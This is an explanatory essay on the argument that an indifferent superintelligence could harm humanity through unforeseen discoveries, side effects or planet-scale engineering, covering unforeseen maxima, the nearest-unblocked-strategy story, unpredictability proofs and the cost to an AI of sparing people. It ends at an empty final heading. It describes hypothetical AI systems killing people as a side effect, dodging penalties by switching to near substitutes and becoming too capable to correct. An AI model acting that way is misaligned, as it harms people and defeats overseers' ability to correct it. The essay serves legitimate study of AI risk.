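# Unforeseen discoveries and large-scale engineering by a superintelligence, and why harm from them is hard to rule out

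## What the argument says

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and engineering. This argument holds that even if a superintelligence left people alone for a very long time, they would still not be safe, because it could at any point find a use for a substance or place, or a reason to carry out a planet-sized project, that would make human life impossible. Much of the other writing about the danger from such systems concerns the period just after someone builds one, when it might fight people for control or use up the resources they need to survive.

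In a hypothetical case, a superintelligence runs most of the industry in the solar system and has nothing against people. It mines asteroids, collects sunlight near Mercury, and leaves Earth alone for six hundred years. Then it discovers how to make a much better computer, which requires enormous amounts of nitrogen. Venus has more nitrogen in its atmosphere than Earth does, but the system can use both supplies, so it sends machines to strip the air from both planets. Everyone on Earth dies because of this discovery, even though the system's goals never changed.

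### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His definition is quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research that might help keep humanity in existence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The argument requires less than either definition. *ARCHES* avoids the term "superintelligence" and uses narrower abilities, such as technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering. A system with that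 ability and no social skills could still make the nitrogen discovery.

An indifferent system gives human survival no weight, for or against, when it chooses what to do. Such a system is not hostile, but it may still want what people own. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses "indifferent" in another sense, to describe a system that is indifferent to the resources humans hold and so has little reason to steal them. The system in the invented case is indifferent in both senses for six hundred years. Then it comes to want the air, and is indifferent only to human survival. Most of the argument depends on that change, because a system can begin to want something new without any change in its values.

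A designer can make a system indifferent to side effects without intending to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. An objective that covers one aspect of the world may implicitly give no value to everything else, and a system that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but only if they anticipate that harm.

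Side-effect harm is harm to people that is neither the goal of a plan nor a means to it. Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives several reasons why an indifferent system would destroy humanity, and only some of them involve side effects. If the system kills people because they might build a rival superintelligence, the killing is a means. If it surrounds the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere) and the Earth freezes, the deaths are a side effect because they contribute nothing to the plan. People could perhaps remove the first motive by making themselves harmless, but that wouldn't keep the Earth from freezing.

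### The steps

1. A superintelligence can consider far more plans than people can. Some of the plans open to it are therefore unforeseen options, meaning plans that no human had considered when judging whether the system was safe.
2. Some of the plans it would value destroy conditions that people need in order to live.
3. An indifferent system does not count that loss when it chooses among plans.
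4. Over a long time, the system has many occasions to find such a plan.
5. So a long record of leaving people alone does not establish that people are safe.

Step 1 rests on the idea that the physical world is a rich domain. The reference article *rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to some intelligence, when it is too large and irregular for that intelligence to find all the best strategies, and when its known rules do not easily exclude most outcomes. The article places tic-tac-toe on paper at the poor end of its scale and the real world at the rich end. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the consequence for designers, who judge whether a goal is safe by the plans they think of, while the system chooses from a larger set.

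Step 2 is that humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. *ARCHES* lists oxygen, liquid water, air pressure, temperature, radiation levels, digestible food and the absence of many poisons. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people cannot survive without machines to protect them. Large changes to the Earth that continue for long enough will tend to violate at least one of these requirements, even if each particular violation is unlikely. For example, suppose there are a hundred requirements and the system's activity has a 1 per cent chance of violating each. If the violations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

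Those numbers are made up, and independence is a strong assumption. *ARCHES* likens an arbitrary AI powerful enough to transform the Earth unstoppably to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. But people will not pick their AI at random, and *ARCHES* concedes that the odds depend on how much effort goes into constraining it. A broken requirement also need not be fatal to the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who argues for extinction must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Losing the atmosphere would come close to ruling out all three, unlike losing one region's rainfall.

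A little notation makes step 3 exact. Let V(p) stand for how well a plan p serves the system's own goals, and S(p) for how well people fare under it. A system that cares about people to degree w ranks plans by

V(p) + w·S(p).

If the system is indifferent to people, then w = 0 and the second term vanishes, so the system takes the air whenever doing so raises V by any amount. If w is above zero, it takes the air only when the gain in V exceeds w times the harm to people.

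The entry *Can the AI be satisfied*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares our position with that of chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered because humans want land and wood, not because humans bear them malice. Humans can keep the territory they have while also moving into the chimpanzees'. The comparison illustrates side-effect harm better than strict indifference, because many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them. Humanity's w is therefore small rather than zero, and chimpanzees still exist.

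Step 4 brings in time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to end human life usually decline to predict how, but hold that it would "eventually" divert resources away from human use. The long-horizon argument has to explain why this would happen eventually. The system keeps learning and its tools improve, so a project that needs too many resources in one century can need far fewer in another. Its circumstances can also change, for example if a source of some material runs out. These changes create many occasions for a harmful discovery, but the total probability of one need not approach certainty, since later occasions might be much less dangerous than earlier ones.

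Step 5 is therefore a limited conclusion about what a quiet record can prove, not a prediction of disaster. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about testing, which may miss a harmful plan because the system's options during development are too limited to include it. Likewise, the six hundred quiet years came before the system discovered what it could do with nitrogen. Each step also needs its own support, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out for AI catastrophes in general. For example, a proof that the world is a rich domain would not show whether anyone will build an indifferent system.

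### Three kinds of unknown

People can fail to foresee a plan because they do not know enough about nature, about what clever engineering can do, or about the consequences of something they already know how to build. Evidence that removes one kind of ignorance may leave the others unchanged.

The most dramatic unforeseen discovery would be an unknown property of a substance or an unknown law of nature. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), recounts the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction. The other, lithium-7, contributed even more energy, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists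 had misjudged how a familiar element would behave in new conditions.

An undiscovered design needs no new facts about nature. Chess players know all the rules of chess, but they cannot list in advance the ways in which Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, will beat them. Similarly, a superintelligence could use only the physics and chemistry in today's textbooks to find a process, a machine or an arrangement of many machines that nobody has thought of. The nitrogen computer could be such a design. If it depended on some unsuspected behaviour of nitrogen, it would also involve an undiscovered property.

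A design that people understand well can still have unnoticed side effects. A South Korean woman was sleeping on her floor when her robot vacuum cleaner treated her hair as dust and got tangled in it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that this problem emerged only after the product reached Asia. Its designers had an incomplete picture of how people use floors. At the scale of a planet, the equivalent would be a by-product of ordinary industry that is harmless in the amounts people have produced so far but turns out to be harmful when machines produce a million times more.

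### Harm that people miss and harm that everyone misses

In the nitrogen case, the harm surprises only the humans. The system knows that people die without air and goes ahead because it doesn't care about their deaths. If it had cared, the same knowledge would have led it to drop the plan. Good values are enough to prevent this kind of harm, even when the plan is far beyond human understanding.

Good intentions are not necessarily enough if neither people nor the system foresees the harm. The Castle Bravo nuclear test poisoned a fishing crew, though nobody running it intended to. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a milder case from Boston, where autonomous cars instructed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The instruction matched what the users wanted, but the cars didn't know they could edge forward and startle the birds. Saisubramanian and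 colleagues conclude that negative side effects can occur even when a system's objective matches its user's goals, because the system's knowledge is incomplete.

Bostrom describes the same kind of accident on the scale of civilization. In what he calls a "Type-0 vulnerability," a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation. Even well-meaning, well-coordinated people may go ahead because they mistakenly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms. A benevolent superintelligence could make the same mistake. It would presumably overlook less than people do, but it would also attempt larger things than people ever have, and nobody knows which of these would affect the risk more.

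A system's values still affect this risk indirectly. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations to find out whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A system that cares about people has a reason to run similar checks and to prefer plans it can reverse. An indifferent system may carry out plans even when it foresees that they will harm people, and it has no reason to look for harms it hasn't foreseen unless they would also damage its own projects.

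### Which steps the opponents deny

The first objection, which is to step 3, is that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. In a reply to Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. An AI would then spare people if it had even a slight preference for human survival, worth only a tiny share of its resources. Christiano thinks there are many plausible ways for a system to end up with such a preference. He still sees a serious risk, largely because AI systems might fight each other or fight humans for control, and in the same reply he puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover nearer 50 per cent than 99.

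The two sides largely agree on what fraction of its resources a superintelligence would give up by sparing humanity. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is inside Christiano's range. Yudkowsky adds that $77 is the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, but Arnault doesn't give someone $77 just because the fraction is so small; he would have to want to. In the notation above, the two sides disagree about whether w is exactly zero or just very small. Soares replied to Christiano that the essay assumes indifference and does not argue for it.

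Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a route to extinction through industrial expansion, the rapid growth of machines, energy use and mining under AI direction. On this route, people die by default if keeping them alive would require the system to give up more than it is motivated to. Estimates of how much it would have to give up are low, but they cover only the plans people know about, and an unforeseen plan could require a different amount.

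The other objection is that known physics leaves little room for surprise. Someone who holds this view can accept that the system is indifferent but rejects the strong form of step 1, and much of step 4 with it, because a superintelligence would soon run out of harmful discoveries if people already knew nearly all the laws that matter. The objection is strongest against undiscovered properties of matter, weaker against undiscovered designs, and very weak against unnoticed side effects. It doesn't affect step 2, since a Dyson sphere that blocked the Earth's sunlight would freeze the planet without any new physics.

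## The case that we cannot foresee what such a system would find useful

Claiming that a superintelligence would never need our air requires knowing something about what it would find useful. Yudkowsky and others argue that people know too little to make this claim, because they have considered only a few of the plans open to such a system, and mostly plans they like. Some of the best plans may also depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet.

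### Plans that depend on missing facts

Yudkowsky gives the example of a person in the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth will cool their houses. This person understands the problem and has sensible ideas, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but will not suggest air conditioning. An air conditioner relies on the relation between a gas's pressure and its temperature, and on electricity to run a compressor, and nobody in the tenth century knew about either. Even with the exact blueprint, this person would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

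A system is strongly uncontainable if it can use plans that we would not recognise as workable even if it showed them to us, because they rest on facts we lack. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, the online reference work where Yudkowsky published much of his thinking on this subject, distinguishes this from ordinary surprise. A program can surprise people while being less capable than they are overall, if it searches among options that people find hard to search. Many anecdotes about AI programs doing odd things fit that description.

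Whether a system is uncontainable also depends on the domain. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, even against a perfect player. A real computer playing the game has options outside those rules. In an example from Arbital, the computer uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but no known law of physics excludes it, which is why the physical world counts as a rich domain.

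In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes two arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains are complicated and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, because the ways people have found to exploit it have often been very surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and it is not obvious why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of nature.

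The historical argument is weaker than it looks because the twentieth century's advantage over the tenth came from hundreds of years of experiments. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence of what accumulated knowledge can do, and only indirectly of what greater intelligence can do. A superintelligence with centuries to run experiments would have both. But chemists and physicists can now rule out many things that nobody in the tenth century could have, and people who think known physics leaves little room for surprise rely on this fact.

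People can fail to foresee a technology even when the gap in knowledge is much shorter than a thousand years. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives the example of William Leahy, the admiral who was chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew about the atomic bomb project, but he said the bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that the Hiroshima design sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know the physics, because it destroys a city by bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry.

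The system in the nitrogen case doesn't have to be strongly uncontainable, since any engineer who saw the design of its new computer might understand it. Strong uncontainability matters more if people hope to protect themselves by reviewing the system's plans, because a reviewer who can't tell why a machine works will have trouble telling what else it does. Some harms would still be obvious. For example, a person from the tenth century who couldn't understand a compressor could still understand that a fleet of machines was carrying off the air.

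### The unforeseen maximum

Designers can also go wrong when they have all the relevant facts. Yudkowsky calls this problem an unforeseen maximum. Let V(p) again stand for how well a plan p serves the system's goals, and S(p) for how well people fare under it. Both are expected values, because nobody knows exactly how a plan will turn out. (Yudkowsky instead uses U for the system's goal and V for human good.) The mistake has three steps.

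1. A programmer thinks of a set of plans, N. The plan in N that best serves the goal is p₁.
2. The plan p₁ is also good for people. The programmer concludes that a system with this goal will carry out p₁, and builds it.
3. The system searches a larger set, M. This set includes p₁, but it also includes a plan p₀ that the programmer never considered and that serves the goal better. The system carries out p₀.

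In symbols, where "argmax" means the plan with the highest value:

p₁ = argmax V(p), for p in N

p₀ = argmax V(p), for p in M

S(p₀) ≪ S(p₁)

The last line, which means that people fare far worse under p₀ than under p₁, doesn't follow from the other two. If M contains everything in N, then the best plan in M serves the goal at least as well as the best plan in N. This gives the programmer a lower limit for V, but no limit for S in either direction. For example, p₀ could be a cure for cancer that nobody had thought of. Whether p₀ turns out to be good or bad for people depends on how V and S are related among plans that nobody has looked at.

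Yudkowsky's example of a bad surprise comes from a 2009 conference, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the gain in compression of its sensory data (roughly, how much more briefly it can describe its observations). Schmidhuber expected this goal to motivate science and art, which would be p₁. Yudkowsky suggested in the question period that the system would do better to build devices that encrypt very regular strings of 1s and 0s and then reveal the key. Before the key arrives, the data look random and the system can't compress them. Afterwards, they compress to almost nothing. The system could repeat this forever without learning anything about the universe.

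The set M can also grow, as it did in the nitrogen case when the system discovered its new computer.

### Why people overlook plans they would dislike

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several guesses about why designers fail to think of p₀. People tend to search for ways to reach a goal that they would be happy with, so someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. They also rely on generalizations that usually hold, for example that tiny molecular objects don't solve most problems. So when they wonder how an AI might produce smiles, they imagine happy people rather than trillions of microscopic smiling faces. Or they notice that making people happy would produce some smiles, and never ask whether something else would produce more. Someone who has found a plan they like may also defend it the way an employee argues for a raise, by claiming it serves the boss's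 interests.

Arbital raises chess as a difficulty for the idea that people can search only for plans they like, since a good player has to look for the opponent's best moves. It suggests that players do this by deliberately taking the opponent's point of view. Someone with warm feelings about an AI might not do the same.

The direct evidence for these guesses is thin. Arbital cites Schmidhuber's talk and two published proposals to train an AI on pictures of smiling faces, and in both cases Yudkowsky suggested the alternative. Psychology offers some independent support. Zhang (2025) explains that people facing an open-ended problem efficiently call to mind a small set of good candidates, but that in some puzzles the correct solution systematically fails to occur to them. This happens even when they are looking for the answer, so they can presumably also miss plans they don't want to find.

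However, Yudkowsky came up with the encryption device during a question period. People can think of bad plans when they try, but they can't be sure the system would choose the worst one they have thought of.

### Why forbidding a plan tends to produce a close substitute

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* tells a story about how forbidding bad plans as they are noticed can fail. An AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts thinking about how to invent a new one. They penalize all psychoactive drugs, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do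 it, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people will take heroin voluntarily. After they penalize that too, it goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, but by then it is too capable for anyone to edit.

The substitutes keep coming because a ban removes a plan without removing whatever made it attractive. If heroin scored well because it produced intense happiness with few resources, other ways of doing so will score nearly as well. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the problem is similar whether designers restrict the system's behaviour or change its reward. If designers had forbidden the system in the nitrogen case to carry nitrogen away from the Earth, it could have built its computers on the ground out of the same air.

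Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect this pattern:

- The system chooses plans by their consequences, or by some other search that a similar plan could also satisfy.
- The domain is rich. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square works in almost the same way.
- The designers can't specify exactly what they value. In chess they can, because they can define checkmate, and so they don't need an endless list of bad positions.

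People who obey the letter of the law behave much the same way. After a government outlaws a profitable practice, they often move to a similar one that is barely legal.

In a reply to the article, Christiano accepts most of this reasoning but doubts that it describes how anyone will build advanced AI. A design that maximizes one thing, minus a penalty for each bad method people have noticed, looks "totally doomed" to him, and he expects reasonable developers to avoid it. Yudkowsky answers that even designs meant to avoid maximizing will probably still do it somewhere once somebody works out the details.

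### What an inspection of plans can tell us

Suppose a system can choose among 1,000,000 plans and will carry out the one that best serves its goals. If people inspect 10 of the plans at random, the chance that the best one is among them is 1 in 100,000.

That number doesn't measure danger, because if all the plans are harmless, people are safe whether or not they inspect the best one. The risk depends on the share of harmful plans among the most useful ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million plans are harmful. If harmful plans are as common among the useful plans as anywhere else, the chance that the best plan is harmful is 1 per cent. But if 80 of the 100 most useful plans are harmful, and the best plan is equally likely to be any of those 100, the chance is 80 per cent.

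We can't distinguish these two cases by inspecting the 10 plans. In both, the chance that all 10 are harmless is about 0.99^10, or 90 per cent, and the chance that they include any of the 100 most useful plans is only about 1 in 1,000.

People don't inspect plans at random. *Counting arguments and AI*, an essay critical of arguments for AI doom, objects that reasoning from the number of options would also seem to prove that a phone's autocorrect can't work, since there are too many possible corrections to check at each keystroke. Autocorrect works because it doesn't check them all. Engineers can similarly concentrate on plans that look useful, which gives them a much better chance than 1 in 100,000 of finding the best one, though nobody knows how much better. But if Arbital is right about what people overlook, their selection is biased toward harmless plans, so we could learn even less from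 ten harmless plans they chose than from ten harmless plans picked at random.

Several things could make the share of harmful plans high. A system with an unlimited goal, such as building as much computing power as possible, will tend to prefer plans that use more matter and energy, and very large plans can easily disturb the narrow conditions that people need. The best plan for a simple goal also tends to be extreme, because the system can set anything the goal leaves out to whatever value helps most. For example, the way to get the most smiles out of a given amount of matter is to make them very small. Most simple goals also leave out the temperature and the amount of oxygen in the air, so the system could set these to levels that people can't survive.

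The share could be low if the goal is modest. A system that wants to prove one theorem can do so in many ways that affect nobody, although it might still cause trouble if it kept building computers to check the proof. The share could also be low if the goal depends on people, since a system that wants its patients to recover does badly under any plan that removes the air. Or the best materials and sources of energy might be far from the Earth, so the system would have little to gain by coming here. These conditions concern the system's goals and the physical world, and establishing them requires separate evidence beyond an inspection of a few plans.

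### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot in principle "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

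The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as it did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* specifies, however, that people can't make such predictions "without machine aid". Even a beginner could predict the program's moves by running a second copy of it. The argument therefore limits what people can predict in their heads, but may not apply to predictions made with a computer. Still, a copy of a system that learns from experiments might need the results of the same experiments to arrive at the same plan.

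The proof also rules out only perfect prediction. A person can predict some of a superintelligence's decisions while being far less intelligent. For example, anyone who knows tic-tac-toe can predict that a superintelligence won't lose at it. Yampolskiy (2020) accepts in *On Controllability of AI* that people can fully verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program with existing tools.

Even individual human decisions can be hard to predict. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines 6,082 chess positions, from games between evenly matched players, in which at least ten moves were within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the best move about 18 per cent of the time and a move outside the top ten about 24 per cent of the time. A statistical model that always predicted the most likely move was right less than 18 per cent of the time. Much of the difficulty comes from having many good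 options, regardless of who is choosing.

People can often predict a result without predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict Kasparov's next move any better than a lesser grandmaster's, but would still bet on Kasparov to win. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but is still confident of arriving.

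Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the point precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects to do much better against RandomBlue. A move the observer thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has an advantage that the observer missed.

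Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that better-than-random prediction remains possible and concludes that people can make AI safer but never perfectly safe. He also quotes people who think a good deal is predictable. Nielsen argues that the laws of physics let us exclude some futures. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and gradually arrange the matter in the region it colonizes to contain as much as possible of whatever it values.

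People can still make some predictions despite the proof, but these give little reassurance about side effects. The passenger can predict that the car will arrive because the driver wants to get there, but can't infer that it will avoid hedgehogs if the driver doesn't care about them. Similarly, someone who knows that a system will get what it wants knows that V will be high, but harm from side effects concerns S. Applied to an indifferent system, Bostrom's prediction implies a very bad outcome for people.

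In an interview on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said that the makers of a tool that schedules flights can list the ways it might go wrong and test for each. They can check, for instance, that no flight leaves after the date when the traveller needs to arrive. For a system that can do novel physics, he doesn't think anyone can guarantee that "what it invents and creates will not be harmful". In his 2020 paper, he also warns that the worst case that planners write down may leave out unknown dangers.

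This argument is more relevant than the proof because it directly concerns harms that nobody has listed. But human physicists can't offer a guarantee either. The Los Alamos calculations about igniting the atmosphere could have contained an error like the one at Castle Bravo. Without a guarantee, the risk could still be close to zero or close to one, so Yampolskiy needs a further reason for putting the chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction above 99 per cent. His reason is that control would have to work forever without a single mistake, however advanced the system became, and he considers this as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

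### Dangers that anyone could discover

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) is less concerned with what an AI would choose than with what there is to discover. He argues that the universe may hold undiscovered capabilities that would be dangerous whether people, an obedient AI or an uncontrolled one found them. The worst of these, which he calls recipes for ruin, are simple, easily executed procedures that could end humanity, or at least do catastrophic damage, and that are nearly impossible to govern.

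Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin yet, but there are candidates. One is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would all be mirror images of those in existing bacteria. Some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them, and that they would spread unchecked and cause mass extinctions. Many scientists who had been pursuing mirror life have publicly abandoned the work. Nielsen argues that a superintelligence matters because it would speed up the search for such recipes. It might quickly uncover some that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

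The underlying idea is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but the urn might contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the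 world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the real world, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom considers this lucky. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion costs only roughly $50,000.

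Nielsen also imagines a planet with a danger that nobody there suspects. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts out fires, and its sand is magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. If they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could ignite the sand. Magnesium burns so hot that the fire would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so it could spread across the planet. The idea would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire.

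Nielsen argues that ordinary matter might be able to do something like this even though it has never happened by chance on Earth. There are so many possible arrangements of matter that only a tiny fraction of them arise by chance, even in billions of years, whereas someone who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous ones. This argument is convincing for arrangements that nature rarely or never produces, but much less so for those it has already produced many times.

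A recipe for ruin has to be easy and take few resources, because the worry is that some small group of people will use it. An indifferent system that runs the industry of a solar system could carry out a plan that is difficult and takes a lot of resources, such as stripping the air from two planets, and it would have no reason to use an easy recipe unless the result served its goals. So such a system could be dangerous even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, and the hypothesis could be true even if no recipe for ruin would serve the system's goals.

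In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that people could find the black balls before anyone draws them. He doubts that random draws from an urn are a good model of invention, because engineers develop each technology through steps they can explain, usually in terms of neighbouring technologies. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies, including ones nobody has built, and mark the dangerous ones. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can find a fault among tens of thousands of parts without knowing every part in detail.

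Ćirković anticipates the objection that such a map would be too complex to draw, and that a technology nobody has predicted is probably only weakly connected to what people already know. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But such errors are also evidence that experts are bad at foreseeing technology, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to draw the map. A good map would enlarge N, the set of plans people have considered, while a superintelligence kept adding to M.

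## The case that sparing people would cost almost nothing

If a superintelligence had even a weak preference for keeping people alive, it would apply that preference to every plan it considered, so people might be safe even from plans they can't foresee. But a weak preference protects people only if the system gives up very little by acting on it. Several writers have tried to estimate how much it would give up, and most of their estimates are tiny.

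### Soares and Christiano

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would use both the Sun and the living things on Earth. It would gain from burning forests and animals whenever they hold more energy than it takes to collect them. The extra energy would let it launch space probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

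Christiano's estimate of what the AI would gain, a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, is based mostly on the time it would lose by sparing people. Factories that multiply as fast as possible would wreck the climate, which Christiano considers a much more plausible cause of human deaths than a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth liveable, the AI would have to accept a delay, probably closer to a month than a year. Christiano considers the energy in living things negligible by comparison.

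Christiano compares this share of resources with what people spend on minor concerns. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on preserving the environment, and even on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But an AI's minor preferences could also work against people. An AI that slightly disliked them, or wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, might kill them even when the resources alone wouldn't justify it.

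Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this. He argued that an AI worried that people might build a rival could assign several superintelligent guards to each person instead of killing everyone, and that the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies. A body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion use 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output.

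Soares replied that the essay assumes indifference. This didn't satisfy Shulman, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

### The energy in living things

Soares recalled, with a warning that the figure came from memory, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. Published figures allow a check:

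- Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life*.
- Carbon makes up about half of dry body mass, the proportion in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*. This gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter.
- Dried crops hold about 18 million joules per kilogram, the value in *Toward predicting photosynthetic efficiency and biomass gain in crop genotypes*. If all living matter is similar, it holds about 2 × 10²² joules.

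*Solar-driven water-splitting provides a solution to the energy problem underpinning climate change* reports that the Sun supplies the Earth with about 120,000 terawatts. That is 1 × 10²² joules a day, so burning every living thing would release about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days.

Living matter holds an average of about 39 million joules per square metre. Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025) gives the incoming sunlight as 340 watts per square metre, or 29 million joules a day. Across the whole planet, living matter therefore holds about 1.3 times the energy of a day's sunlight, rather than Soares's ten times. His figure would be right for a forest with about 16 kilograms of dry matter per square metre, and many mature tropical forests have more.

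How useful this fuel would be depends on how much power the system already has. The philosopher Toby Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). At that rate, all living matter would last about fifty years as fuel, so a system that had just taken over the world's power stations might find it useful. A system that collected the Sun's whole output would get the same energy in 50 microseconds.

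### The price of waiting

Ord also calculates what a civilization loses by setting out late. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a traveller leaving today at nearly the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of these become unreachable each year. In volume, the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. We can use this rate to convert a delay into the share it loses of everything the system could ever reach.

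| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion |
| 5,000 years | 1 in a million |

Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to a delay of two days to five years, which includes his guess of about a month. If cosmologists are wrong about the acceleration, Ord's figures would no longer apply.

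Ord concludes that humanity has little reason to hurry, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. The same arithmetic applies to a superintelligence. It might wait a year for its own reasons, which would keep the Earth liveable in the meantime without any further sacrifice. But if living humans added one part in 5 billion to the chance that the system would lose everything, sparing them would reduce its expected gains as much as a year's delay would.

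These estimates assume a patient system. If it instead valued each year's results 3 per cent less than the previous year's, a month's delay would reduce their value by about a quarter of one per cent. A system willing to give up one millionth of its resources to keep people alive would then accept a delay of about seventeen minutes to do so.

### Greenblatt's estimates

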